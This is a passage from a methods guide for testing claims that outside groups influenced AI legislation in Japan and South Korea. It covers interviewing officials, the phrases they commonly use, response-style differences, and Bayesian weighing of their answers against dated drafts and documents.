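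Officials also have recent reasons to distrust a promise that their remarks are off the record. The Japan Times' *Off the record should mean off the record* (2023) discusses a close aide whom Prime Minister Fumio Kishida fired for remarks about sexual minorities at an off-the-record session with reporters. A January 2026 column from the Canon Institute for Global Studies criticizes calls to dismiss another official over an off-the-record remark about nuclear weapons. Both remarks were far more controversial than anything about an AI clause, but an official who remembers these cases may be guarded for reasons unrelated to *tatemae*.

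### Agreement before the meeting

In Japanese offices, *nemawashi* means talking to everyone who could object to a proposal before the meeting that approves it. Ministries everywhere do this, but in Tokyo it can leave the formal meeting with almost nothing to decide.

The AI Promotion Act is an example. A study group under the government's AI Strategic Council had been working since the summer of 2024, and the two bodies met jointly on 26 December from 10:00 to 10:30 (Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024). In that half hour, the council adopted a draft report calling for a law, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his government to present a bill promptly (The Japan Times, 2024). Ministries had presumably agreed on the main points beforehand, in conversations that the minutes don't cover.

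An evaluator will learn little by asking what happened at the meeting. It's better to ask the official who took the draft around beforehand, "Whom did you show it to first, and what did they want changed?" She may remember that one ministry removed a sentence, even if she can't say who first proposed it. But if a dozen people adjusted a sentence before anyone approved it, "we all agreed on it" may be a fair description.

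Advisory councils, or study groups, also help explain why Japanese officials may not acknowledge an outside organization's influence. Ministries use these councils of professors, lawyers, companies and associations to discuss a policy before drafting a law. Officials usually choose the members and write the first draft of the report, so critics see the councils as a cover for decisions the ministry has already made. But outside ideas can also reach a ministry through a council. Once an idea is in the report, officials can call it the council's recommendation without mentioning the organization that suggested it to a member.

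The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, the AI study group's membership list, has 14 names. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired the group, and his deputy was Akiko Murakami, who directed the government's AI Safety Institute. The others included lawyers, academics, a consumer adviser and people from Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, but the list shows nobody affiliated with an AI safety organization outside government. The group also heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others, according to the AI Strategic Council's *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, a summary of the interim report. The first witness listed for one September 2024 session was an AI policy specialist from Google Asia Pacific (Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024).

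An AI safety organization could still have reached the group through a member or a witness. Murakami is the obvious person to ask, though she may prefer to credit her own institute. An academic member who has no part in running the policy has less reason to play down outside influence.

### What an organization could claim about Japan's Act

The government invited public comments from 27 December 2024, the day after Ishiba ordered the bill, until 23 January 2025. The Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) counts 4,557 comments, with 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organizations. A revised draft went to the next joint meeting, and the cabinet approved the bill on 28 February, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025). An organization that first commented in January can't have caused the decision to legislate. An evaluator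 can compare the December and February versions of the report and ask the secretariat which comments led to the changes.

Claims of influence over the law's general direction are harder to believe. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting on the revised draft, Digital Minister Masaaki Taira said Japan would not waver from its aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country in the world. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* traces that aim to a 2024 white paper and connects the law's lack of penalties to low AI investment in Japan.

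Japan did not always clearly favor light regulation. Habuka (2025) writes in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that two publications in the first half of 2024 strongly signaled new regulation. If a safety organization helped produce those signals, its influence may have disappeared by February 2025. Or it may have kept the final law from being even weaker, an example of Dür's counteractive lobbying. The evaluator can ask what the secretariat expected the law to contain in June 2024 and who argued for a weaker one. She should also ask about the American election in November 2024, because it might have led the government to soften its plans regardless of what Japanese industry said.

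The Cabinet Office's *Overviews of Interim Report* says that, after the proposed measures, the government should keep reviewing the legal system to mitigate future risks. That sentence would suit a counterfactual interview, because a safety organization would have reason to want such a promise, and an official could say which draft first contained it and whether anyone opposed it.

Membership of a council is weaker evidence. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) lists Koichi Takahashi, the head of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese AI safety group, as a member of one of its councils. That council isn't the study group that worked on the Act, and the list dates from 7 March 2025, a week after the cabinet approved the bill. Takahashi may have influenced the ministry's other work, or people he knew on the study group, but the list shows only that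 officials had a way to hear his views.

An evaluator who can choose the subject might do better to ask about the guidelines on AI research and use that followed the Act. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* dates their approval to 19 December 2025, so officials have to look back less than a year. The guidelines ask companies to ensure "adequate safety", and an organization that supplied a definition or example of that term could point to the wording.

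An evaluator checking claims about Japan's AI Safety Institute also has to find the right office. According to the institute (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025), its structure includes 12 ministries and 5 organizations, with a council led by the Cabinet Office that reviews government policy. Staff at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses the institute, may know how it runs but not why the government founded it.

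### Transfers and secrecy in Tokyo

Japanese ministries prefer generalists and usually move career officials every two or three years, often in summer. Suppose that everyone stays for exactly the same time and that their starting dates are spread evenly. Of the officials in post on 26 December 2024, the share still there 22 months later, in October 2026, would be:

two-year posts: 1 − 22/24 = 8%

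three-year posts: 1 − 22/36 = 39%

Most of the people who know how the report came about probably work somewhere else now. The evaluator should ask each successor to say who held the post in December 2024, where that person went, and whether the handover notes mention outside organizations. Politicians leave even sooner. An old entry in Country Studies puts cabinet ministers' average time in a post at under a year, and Japan has had three prime ministers since its AI Strategic Council first met in 2023.

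Transfers can make officials freer to talk, because an official who now works on fisheries no longer has to defend the AI law. But she still belongs to the same civil service. Stanescu describes a 2014 reform that centralized control over bureaucratic appointments in a new Cabinet bureau. A senior official who hopes for promotion may therefore hesitate to attribute a clause to a think tank rather than to the prime minister's policy.

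Article 100 of Japan's National Public Service Act forbids officials to disclose secrets they learn at work, even after they leave, on penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine. The Supreme Court has interpreted "secret" to mean information that isn't public and deserves protection in substance, so a ministry can't make something a secret just by labeling it one. This legally gives officials more room to speak than Article 17 of the EU's Staff Regulations, which covers any information that isn't already public. But a cautious official won't work out the legal meaning of "secret" during an interview. The evaluator can instead request documents under Japan's disclosure law, since ministries' record-keeping rules have called for notes of outside meetings that affect policy since 2017. If an official says she met Larkfield twice, the evaluator can request the notes of both meetings.

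Japanese officials have answered questions about influence when researchers approached them systematically. *Bureaucrats and Politicians in Policymaking* (Muramatsu and Krauss 2014, first published in 1984) used a survey of 251 higher civil servants and 101 members of parliament. A second survey, in the mid-1980s, asked officials about their relations with politicians and pressure groups, according to a summary in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research. A third, between 2001 and 2003, covered officials, parliamentarians and leaders of interest groups. According to KAKEN's *2003 Fiscal Year Final Research Report Summary*, officials by then saw themselves as less influential.

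The decline could reflect real changes, since politicians had also come to rely less on officials for information, or officials may have learned to sound modest in years when politicians were attacking them. The surveys show that senior officials will talk about influence in general, but not how accurately an official would answer about one organization's influence on one clause.

### Differences in how people use rating scales

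Some evidence on national differences is quantitative. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analyzed answers to 57 questions, each on a seven-point scale, from 11th-grade students: 944 in Sendai, 1,357 in Taipei, 2,174 in two American areas and 687 in two Canadian cities. The table gives the average number of questions on which a student chose the middle of the scale or one of its ends.

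| Students | Chose the midpoint (4) | Chose an extreme (1 or 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Taiwan | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 11.7 | 15.0 |

Japanese students chose the midpoint for 30% of the questions, and American students for 21%. Chen and colleagues call the differences small, but by their own figures the gap is about 0.86 standard deviations. It had little effect on the comparison between the countries, though. Japanese and American averages differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions. They still differed on 46 when the researchers merged the seven answer points into three, and on 47 when they also dropped the midpoint answers. The differences in averages therefore mostly reflected disagreement about the questions themselves.

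Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarizes her 2006 mail survey in 26 countries. Japan had the highest rates of middle answers and disagreement and the lowest rate of agreement. She doesn't describe the respondents in that summary. Yamazaki (1986) cites an earlier example, a 1967 study in which Japanese students rated inkblots more neutrally than American students did.

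Surveys of high school students are weak evidence of how officials will answer. The students were about 17 and filled in forms about their schoolwork, friends and ideas. A 45-year-old section head answers a visitor aloud, about an organization she may meet again, after twenty years of training in what her ministry can say. The students in Chen's study are now about as old as the officials, so their answers as teenagers may tell us something about that generation, but they don't show how a career in a ministry has changed it.

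The studies also conflict with what interviewers report. Hartley warns that Japanese interviewees tend to answer leading questions with meaningless yeses and are unlikely to correct an interviewer's mistakes. Yet Harzing's respondents in Japan agreed with questionnaire statements less than those from any other country in the study. Both can be true if people will contradict a printed statement but not a visiting interviewer. An evaluator should then expect more courtesy in a meeting than questionnaire results suggest, and should offer choices ("Would it have been five days, ten, or something else?") instead of asking whether the number would have stayed at five.

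Midpoint answers can distort the comparison with a placebo organization. Suppose an official in Brussels gives Larkfield 6 and the placebo 2, while an official in Tokyo with the same opinions stays closer to the middle and gives them 5 and 3. The gap is four points in Brussels and two in Tokyo, although Larkfield had equal influence in both cities. Subtracting the placebo's score doesn't correct for this, so an evaluator shouldn't compare the gaps in the two cities. Harzing found that asking people to rank items eliminated these differences in style. But a ranking forces one item into first place, as in Louisiana, so the evaluator should allow ties and add "none of them" as an item.

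None of this evidence can be extended to Seoul, because Chen and colleagues had no Korean sample, and Harzing found that China and Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan each had their own pattern.

### Arranging and conducting the interview in Tokyo

In *Why I can't give introductions to people in Japan* (2012), an anthropologist explains that if she introduced a visitor to someone, she would have to fix any problems the visitor caused and would owe that person a favor. So if Larkfield's director introduces the evaluator, the official is doing the director a favor, which is a reason to be kind about Larkfield. A university or a former official with no stake in the clause is a better choice to make the introduction. But introductions aren't always necessary. Koh, who based *Japan's Administrative Elite* on many short visits, recalls that officials received him without proper introductions and gave him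 unpublished documents.

By his own impression, Hartley had far more success with printed letters than his colleagues reported with emails, which fits the randomized trial with German and British politicians. He sent the letter in several languages, attached his business card, and wrote to local offices instead of headquarters.

A ministry may ask for the questions in advance. Hartley never sends a full list, because interviewees then prepare their answers, but he has sent a few bullet points to people he especially wanted to meet. An evaluator has reason to share more, because an official with two days to check her files will give more accurate dates. One compromise is to send the published drafts and the questions about them, but withhold the counterfactual question and the names of the organizations. If the official has to send written answers approved by her superiors, the evaluator should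 treat them as the ministry's position.

In Tokyo, two officials will often come to an interview. Hartley thinks the second usually comes to cover another area or check facts, and only occasionally to manage publicity. A second official helps with dates but makes it harder to get a candid answer to the counterfactual question, because a junior official who typed the number is unlikely to contradict the director sitting next to her. The evaluator can ask both officials the factual questions together and email each the counterfactual ones afterward, since Hartley found his interviewees very open to follow-up questions. Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) want researchers to report the format, length and recording of every interview. In Tokyo it also makes sense to report who else was in the room, and to count a joint answer as one answer.

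Hartley advises against asking for a signed consent form at the start because he thinks it makes interviewees more guarded. Consent matters more here than in his research because of the secrecy rules and the undisclosed client, so the evaluator should at least ask for it aloud, as the script for the testing clause does. His advice to allow silence is easier to accept. In his experience, Japanese interviewees are comfortable with it, and an interviewer who waits after "What makes you think so?" may get an answer that a second question would have cut off.

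The evaluator should brief the interpreter. In Bangalore, drivers gave the most flattering answers to Dell's foreign interviewer, who worked through a translator. Grammar also causes problems, because Japanese and Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. An interpreter who hears "decided on fifteen days" has to supply "we", "the minister" or "the council", so the evaluator should ask "who decided?" each time. The usual Japanese conditional can mean "if" or "when", so the interpreter should say explicitly that the paper did arrive and that the official is to imagine it hadn't. The interpreter should translate hedges such as "might have" literally. Interpretation roughly doubles the time, so the 45-minute script may take an hour and a half.

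In *The 800-Pound Gaijin in the Room*, Aldrich (2009) argues that fieldworkers are outsiders (*gaijin*) anywhere because of what they want from people, so nationality may not fully explain why a foreign evaluator's interview is stiff. A Japanese evaluator working for a campaign group would be an outsider in the ministry too. Researchers have overcome this mainly by spending time there. The legal scholar David Johnson made over 200 extended visits to the Kobe prosecutors' office, according to a review of *Doing Fieldwork in Japan*, a 2003 handbook that includes a chapter by the political scientist John Campbell on research among bureaucrats. Few evaluators can do that to study one policy clause, and they should expect less candor than Johnson got.

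### Phrases to expect in Tokyo

| Phrase | What it may mean | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| *"Sankō ni shimashita."* ("We used it for reference.") | Somebody read it, or copied from it, or filed it | "Which page did you use, and in which draft?" |
| *"Yūshikisha ni giron shite moraimashita."* ("We had the experts discuss it.") | The idea came through the council, or officials had it first | "Was it in the draft the secretariat gave them?" |
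| *"Sōgōteki ni handan shimashita."* ("We took everything into account.") | A refusal to rank the reasons, or several sufficient causes | "If you had to drop one of these three, which would have changed the text least?" |
| *"Moto moto kentō shite imashita."* ("We were already considering it.") | Substitution, hindsight or reluctance to credit an outsider | "Is there a document from before April that mentions it?" |
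| *"Zenninsha no toki no koto desu."* ("That was in my predecessor's time.") | She doesn't know, or she would rather not say | "Where does your predecessor work now?" |
| A long silence | She is thinking, or hopes for another question | Wait, then offer two concrete alternatives |

### Transfers, secrecy and gifts in Seoul

Officials in Seoul also change posts often. South Korean rules set a minimum stay of two or three years, depending on rank and period, but allow many exceptions, and critics have complained for decades that officials leave before they understand their subject. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the same day the Japanese council met, so the calculation for two-year posts gives the same 8% still in post. If the typical stay is only 18 months, nobody from that time would be left. Many ministries, including the science ministry that prepared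 the law, are in Sejong, about 120 kilometers south of the capital, so an evaluator who stays in Seoul will meet mostly parliamentary aides and former officials.

South Korea's secrecy law resembles Japan's. Article 60 of the State Public Officials Act requires officials to keep secrets they learn at work, even after they leave, and the Criminal Act punishes leaks with up to two years in prison. Investigations may worry officials more than the secrecy law. In 2020, prosecutors charged three industry ministry officials over the deletion of files about the early closure of a nuclear reactor, and the courts eventually acquitted them. An official who remembers the case has reason to be careful about which drafts and messages she mentions, whether or not an outsider influenced her. The script's last question should therefore first ask for the dates of published texts.

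South Korea's Improper Solicitation and Graft Act, in force since 2016, limits what officials can accept from people with an interest in their work, including how much a meal can cost. It also forbids improper requests to officials, with an exception for civic organizations that propose changes to laws in the public interest. An official can safely say that an organization sent a proposal through official channels. She may be less willing to mention one that paid for her trip to a conference, even if she learned more at the conference than from the proposal. The evaluator can ask separately what the official read, which events she attended and who organized them. The evaluator shouldn't offer dinner or a fee, which could embarrass the official and make her answers look bought.

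### The president's office and the Assembly

South Korean officials often say that a decision came from the president's office, and often it did. But that answer may also end the conversation, because neither the official nor the evaluator can check it soon. Presidents serve a single five-year term, each new president brings new secretaries, and a departing president can seal sensitive records for up to 15 years. Some secretaries are on loan from ministries, and an official who has returned from such a loan may know who briefed the secretary in charge.

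This explanation needs particular care for the AI Basic Act. The Assembly passed it twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, so the final weeks of bargaining took place as his office was losing power. Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, and his government wrote the decree that fills in the law's details. People who served under Yoon may be able to explain only the Act, and Lee's staff only the decree. Both may be tempted to credit their own president with the popular parts.

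The Assembly is a better place to trace particular wording. Its science committee merged 19 bills into one text, and the bills and the published subcommittee minutes show which member's version contained a clause. Each member employs about nine people, and the aide who wrote a bill may know who supplied the wording. Aides depend on their member for their jobs and move between offices, so they can be hard to find two years later. But they have fewer reasons than civil servants to deny outside help, and may even exaggerate it to show that their member's bill had experts behind it.

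### Two clauses to ask about in Seoul

In February 2023, a subcommittee of South Korea's National Assembly approved an earlier AI bill under which companies could offer new AI products first and face regulation later. Digital rights groups such as Jinbonet campaigned against this principle, and the National Human Rights Commission also objected. The bill lapsed in May 2024, and the Act that passed in December doesn't contain the principle. Any of the campaigners could claim this as a success, but the commission's objection alone might have been enough to persuade the ministry. The evaluator should ask a ministry official when the ministry gave up the principle and which objection persuaded it, and then what would have happened if the commission had objected but the groups had not campaigned.

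The second concerns the most powerful models. The Act requires their developers to assess and reduce risks once the computing power used in training passes a threshold, which the decree puts at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth of that. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used 10^26, so the Korean number may simply be American. Korea had also hosted an AI summit in May 2024 at which leading companies promised to manage severe risks, so a foreign AI safety organization that claims credit for the duty has to show what it added to that. An interviewer could ask:

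1. "Where did the ministry first see 10^26? Did anyone propose 10^25?"
2. "Imagine that no outside group had written to you about the threshold, and that the American order and the summit had happened as they did. What is the chance, out of 100, that the decree would have had the same number?"
3. "If the number had been lower, which Korean companies would have complained?"

The third question lets the official discuss a rival explanation without naming an outsider who influenced her. If she says that a threshold of 10^25 would have brought a particular company under the rules, the evaluator can check whether that company commented on the draft.

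### Interviewing Korean officials

Hartley interviewed Japanese, Chinese and South Korean people during his fieldwork in Southeast Asia. He found the Japanese much more open than the others, and he says that most East Asian interviewees come to interviews in pairs. This is thin evidence about Seoul, because it reflects one European researcher's dealings with people posted abroad, and he may also have been better prepared for Japan, his specialty. At most, it gives an evaluator a reason to allow more time for refusals in Seoul.

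The advice for Tokyo on introductions, interpreters and advance questions is a sensible starting point for Seoul, but the evaluator should test it in the first two or three interviews. If officials there answer the factual questions freely in front of a superior and then send fuller answers by email, she should change the order of the remaining interviews. She should also check each official's current title, because addressing a director by a former, lower rank would needlessly damage goodwill. Korean has a verb form that marks an imagined past more clearly than Japanese does, so the counterfactual question may be easier to ask in Korean.

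### Phrases to expect in Seoul

| Phrase | What it may mean | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| *"Uigyeoneul suryeomhaetseumnida."* ("We gathered opinions.") | A hearing or consultation took place, whatever came of it | "Which opinion changed the next version?" |
| *"Wieseo gyeoljeongdwaetseumnida."* ("It was decided above.") | A real order from the minister or president's office, or a way to stop | "What did your division recommend before that?" |
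| *"Gukhoeeseo bakkwieotseumnida."* ("The Assembly changed it.") | The wording came from a member's bill, or from the ministry through a friendly member | "Whose bill had it first?" |
| *"Geullobeol gijune matchwotseumnida."* ("We followed the global standard.") | She copied a foreign law, or an organization told her what the standard was | "Which country's text did you have in front of you, and who gave it to you?" |
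| *"Damdangjaga bakkwieotseumnida."* ("The person in charge has changed.") | Nobody in the office knows, or the office prefers not to say | "Who signed the draft decree?" |
| *"Gongsik ipjangeun eopseumnida."* ("We have no official position.") | She can't speak for the ministry, but may speak about dates | "Could you check this chronology for mistakes?" |

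## Weighing the answers and reporting them

After the interviews, the evaluator has to decide how far each answer should change her mind about the organization's claim. As with denials, an answer supports the claim only if officials would give it more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the answer if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

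### One claim and four possible answers

Suppose the Larkfield Institute claims that, without its paper, testers would have had fewer than fifteen days. The probabilities here are illustrative. Before the interviews, the evaluator gives the claim a 20% chance, because other people also wanted more days. She expects an official to say "yes, it would have been different" half the time if the claim is true. If it is false, she expects a yes a quarter of the time, from officials who are being polite or have confused Larkfield with someone else. The likelihood ratio is 50% / 25% = 2.

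Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An official's yes doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a 33% chance. If 200 of 1,000 claims like this one are true, officials would say yes to 100 of those and to 200 of the 800 false ones, so again only a third of the yeses would be right.

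| Answer | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Chance, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it would have been different" | 50% | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| The same yes where officials are very courteous | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| "No, it would have been the same" | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 14% |
| A specific account that the evaluator can check | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |

In the courteous setting, the evaluator hears more yeses and learns less from each, but she learns more from a no than she would in the less courteous setting. In the courteous setting, 20% of officials would deny a true claim and 40% would deny a false one, so a no lowers the chance that the claim is true to 11%. In the less courteous setting, a no lowers it only to 14%, because half the officials would deny a true claim out of hindsight or reluctance.

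An official might say, "I opened the Larkfield paper on 10 April, copied the worked example on page 12, and changed five to fifteen in the draft I sent round on the 14th." An official who was only being polite would seldom invent such a specific account. But the students in Bangalore also gave details when they praised one of two identical videos for its sharper picture, so an account deserves a ratio of 10 only if the evaluator can check it.

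These figures also show that a vague yes is weak evidence for a claim. Suppose every official who gives a specific account also says yes. Then 60 of the 100 yeses to true claims come with such an account, as do 24 of the 200 yeses to false claims, which leaves 40 vague yeses to true claims and 176 to false ones. If an official says yes but has nothing to add when the evaluator asks "What makes you think so?", the chance that the claim is true is 19%, slightly lower than before the interview.

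### Three colleagues with the same story

Three officials in one unit may all say yes. If each answered from her own memory, the evaluator could multiply the ratios (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), and the chance would rise from 20% to 67%. If all three are repeating a story the office settled on long ago, the second and third answers add no evidence, and the chance rises only to 33%.

Most cases lie in between. In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide to using Bayes' rule in evaluation, Befani (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, halving the gap between the two probabilities for an answer that partly depends on an earlier one, and halving it again if the dependence is stronger. For the second colleague, 50% and 25% become about 44% and 31%. Halving the gap twice for the third gives about 41% and 34%, and the chance after all three interviews is 45%. The rule has no deeper justification,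 but it is better than treating the three officials' answers as independent.

Befani also warns that people may agree more when a claim is false. Staff who want to mislead an evaluator have a reason to coordinate their stories beforehand, while people describing real events may worry less about contradicting one another.

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) weighed two interviews about Chile's 2005 tax reform. A finance ministry official and the former president both said that the president's appeal to equality had forced the opposition to give way. The president added that the tax subsidy "never would have been eliminated" if he hadn't taken the opposition candidate at his word. Fairfield and Charman counted the interviews as one piece of evidence, because the two men's circles had surely discussed the matter, and gave it a likelihood ratio of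 10.

That seems generous. They admit that people in government had a reason to tell this story even if it was false, because it made them look good. They rely on their own knowledge of the two informants, which a reader can't check.

### Bayesian process tracing

Bayesian process tracing applies likelihood ratios to every step between the suspected cause and the outcome. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) presents a version called Contribution Tracing and demonstrates it on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

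Befani's example from Uganda is closer to the Larkfield case. A network called the Poverty and Conservation Learning Group said it had influenced the Uganda Wildlife Authority. Tourists pay a fee to visit the mountain gorillas, and the Authority had raised the local community's share of it from $5 to $10. The evaluators narrowed the claim until they could test it. The group had studied why people kept using the park illegally, found that they resented how little they received, and written to the Authority to request exactly that increase. A member of the group who also belonged to the Authority had then argued for the increase there.

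Befani combines four observations to assess the claim that the group contributed to the decision: conversations that mentioned the research, the letter, the absence of any rival report with similar conclusions, and board minutes in which the member proposed the change. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.1386 if the claim is true and 0.00084 if it is false, a ratio of 165. If the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, the evidence raises that to 99.4%. A starting chance of 20% would rise to about 98%.

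But the 99.4% refers to a contribution, not to a counterfactual. The Authority may already have been considering an increase, which Befani treats as a separate claim that would need its own written evidence. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of the Ugandan work, rejects the usual counterfactual analysis as too simple for policy change. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from IIED, which ran the project, also warns that the method can't estimate an intervention's net effect. An evaluator who wants a counterfactual answer has to include the counterfactual in the claim, as in "fewer than fifteen days without the paper", and estimate the number of days separately.

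Fairfield and Charman would also object to the phrase "if the claim is false", because a claim can be false in many ways. In Chile, members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the tax subsidy several times before but always dropped the idea because the right resisted. She and Charman judged this testimony 1,000 times more probable if the president's appeal explained the reform than if Chile's consensual institutions did, but only twice as probable as if the right's wealthy supporters had lost interest in the subsidy.

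The same problem affects Larkfield's claim. Suppose the evaluator replaces the one vague alternative with two, each with a 40% chance. Either the trade association's letter raised the number, or officials copied it from the cybersecurity rules. If the letter was the cause, 40% of officials might credit Larkfield by mistake, but only 10% might if the number came from the rules. The average is still 25%, so a yes raises Larkfield's chance from 20% to 33%, as before. But it also raises the trade association's chance from 40% to 53%, so the association remains the more probable explanation. The evaluator should ask about its letter next.

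Some evaluators use the method without numbers. In Befani's scheme, a claim has strong support when both the informants who would like it to be true and those who would like it to be false confirm it. If only those who would like it to be false confirm it, the evidence is contradictory. Fairfield and Charman think such categories are unnecessary because evidence is always a matter of degree. Befani partly agrees, and shows that in two contradictory cases with the same labels, the probability that the claim is true can stay at 50% or fall to 13%, depending on the numbers.

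Counterfactual answers can also get too much weight. Befani describes a British energy evaluation that asked companies whether they would have invested without a government scheme, and she classes "we would have invested regardless" as evidence that nearly settles the matter in either direction. But McKenzie's Nigerian prizewinners misjudged how their own firms would have done without the money, which suggests that such answers deserve much less weight.

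### Are the numbers only guesses?

One objection is that an evaluator who chooses 50% and 25% is also choosing her conclusion. Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They write that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research, and that precise figures may hide the vagueness of the words they replace. In a 2011 exchange about advocacy evaluation, Teles and Schmitt complained that a formal planning tool can make a funder feel rigorous when she is using her judgment. Rick Davies, an evaluator who took a three-day course in Befani and Stedman-Bryce's method, recommends it but notes that non-specialists who can't follow the calculation still have to trust the evaluator.

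An evaluator can publish ranges instead of single figures. Suppose that skeptical and sympathetic readers would put the initial chance that policy would have differed anywhere between 10% and 40%, and would give a plain yes a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 3. The chance after the yes is then between 12% and 67%, so the yes settles almost nothing. For a specific account with a ratio between 4 and 20, the range is 31% to 93%. Fairfield and Charman say that ranges merely move the arbitrariness somewhere else, and someone does still have to choose the endpoints. But a reader who sees the range of 12% to 67% won't mistake a single figure such as 33% for a measurement.

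The evaluator should also set the figures before the first interview and give a dated copy to someone outside the study. Otherwise, she may hear a charming official say yes and then decide that such officials are rarely wrong. She can ask a skeptic and a supporter of the organization to estimate the probabilities separately. If they disagree about the 25%, a placebo organization can help settle it. For accounts unlike any she planned for, she will have to choose a ratio after the interview, and she should say so in her report.

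The calculation has other drawbacks. Fairfield and Charman found that a day or two of workshops wasn't enough to teach the method. Their analysis of the Chilean reform, one of four cases in Fairfield's original article, was longer than the article itself. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett 2021), a later reply to critics, is much more positive about what the approach can do for qualitative research. A sensible evaluator would do the calculation only for the one or two claims on which a funding decision depends, where the figures at least show a funder and an organization exactly what they disagree about.

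### Three accounts of the same decision

Arts and Verschuren's 1999 design, which sets an organization's account beside other players' accounts and the researcher's own analysis, is useful even to an evaluator who never calculates anything. The Larkfield case might look like this:

| Possible influence | Larkfield's account | Other players' accounts | Evaluator's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing is in the rules | "Our paper put it there." | Two governments wanted it anyway. | The draft of 3 March already required it, so the claim fails. |
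| Testers get fifteen days instead of five | "We won ten days." | The drafter credits Larkfield, and the industry department credits the trade association. | The number changed a week after the paper appeared, so influence is probable but disputed. |
| The guidance contains a worked example | Larkfield doesn't mention it. | The drafter says she copied it. | It matches page 12 of the paper, so Larkfield probably had an influence it didn't know about. |

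An organization's claim of credit is weak evidence, because it would probably claim credit either way. If 90% of organizations would claim a success they had earned and 70% would claim one they hadn't, the claim is only about 1.3 times as likely when it is true. An admission that the clause would have passed anyway is much stronger evidence. The other people interviewed should include rivals and opponents as well as officials, because a trade association, for example, may know exactly what it asked for and when.

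The accounts may also be less independent than they look. An official who read in Larkfield's annual report that the organization "won ten days" may repeat this a year later as her own memory. The evaluator should find out what each person has read about the episode since.

### Checking an answer against documents

Dated drafts are the most useful documents for a claim about wording. The drafter's account put the change to fifteen days in a draft of 14 April. The evaluator can decide in advance what finding that draft, or a different one, would mean:

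| What the evaluator finds | Probability if Larkfield's claim is true | Probability if false | Chance, starting from 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days in early April, fifteen on 14 April | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Fifteen days already on 2 April, before the paper | 1% | 20% | 11% |
| No draft between March and June | 39% | 60% | 62% |

A draft that fits the drafter's story doesn't rule out the influence of the trade association, whose letter arrived on 24 March. A missing draft makes the story slightly less likely, but only because the evaluator expected the ministry to keep drafts. If the ministry routinely deletes them, a missing draft isn't evidence either way.

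Copied text can be much stronger evidence. In another of Befani's cases, a city's resilience strategy contained about 650 words that matched a set of outside recommendations almost exactly and were missing from the version written before the recommendations. Befani put the probability of such a long match at 1% if the recommendations had influenced the city and 0.001% if they hadn't. That ratio of 1,000 raised the probability that they had influenced it from 50% to 99.9%. The result holds only if the two texts had no common source, and Befani could think of none. A match on the number fifteen is much weaker evidence, since ministries use that number all the time.

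Emails can show when a paper arrived, who forwarded it and what the official wrote about it that day. An evaluator can request them under the access laws of all four places, but if an official discussed the clause only by telephone, there will be no emails about it to release. A refusal to release an email isn't evidence that it mentions Larkfield.

Minutes are better evidence of who proposed something than of why others agreed. The Ugandan board minutes were strong evidence because they recorded a particular member asking for a particular sum. An entry such as "The meeting discussed stakeholder views" would not have helped. Minutes are also edited, and an official may have removed an outside group's name before approving them. If the minutes and an interview conflict, the evaluator should go back to the official with the date and ask her to explain.

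These documents can show that the drafter used the paper, and when, but not what would have happened without it. To judge whether a colleague would have found another source by June, the evaluator still depends on what officials say and on what other groups had already written.

### What the report should disclose

Readers need to know how the evaluator chose the claims and the people. If the organization picked the three successes it was proudest of, readers can learn little from the results about the rest of its work. According to Coffman's *Week 9*, a post on new methods of evaluating advocacy, Oxfam's British branch avoided this problem by choosing about eight campaigns a year at random for an outside evaluator to assess. Davies asks what happens to claims that the evidence doesn't support. The report should print them alongside the supported ones.

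For the people, the evaluator can adapt the interview appendix that Bleich and Pekkanen propose, a table with one row for everyone she tried to reach:

| Person | How found | Result | Format and record | Days without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, drafter | Ministry directory | Interviewed | In person, 50 minutes, notes | 5 |
| B, same unit | Named by A | Interviewed | Video, 20 minutes, recording | 5 |
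| C, head of the unit | Ministry directory | Interviewed | In person, 45 minutes, notes | 5 |
| D, industry department | Named by C | Interviewed | In person, 40 minutes, recording | 15 |
| E, political adviser | Named by C | Refused, no reason | | |
| F, former official | Named by A | No reply to two letters | | |

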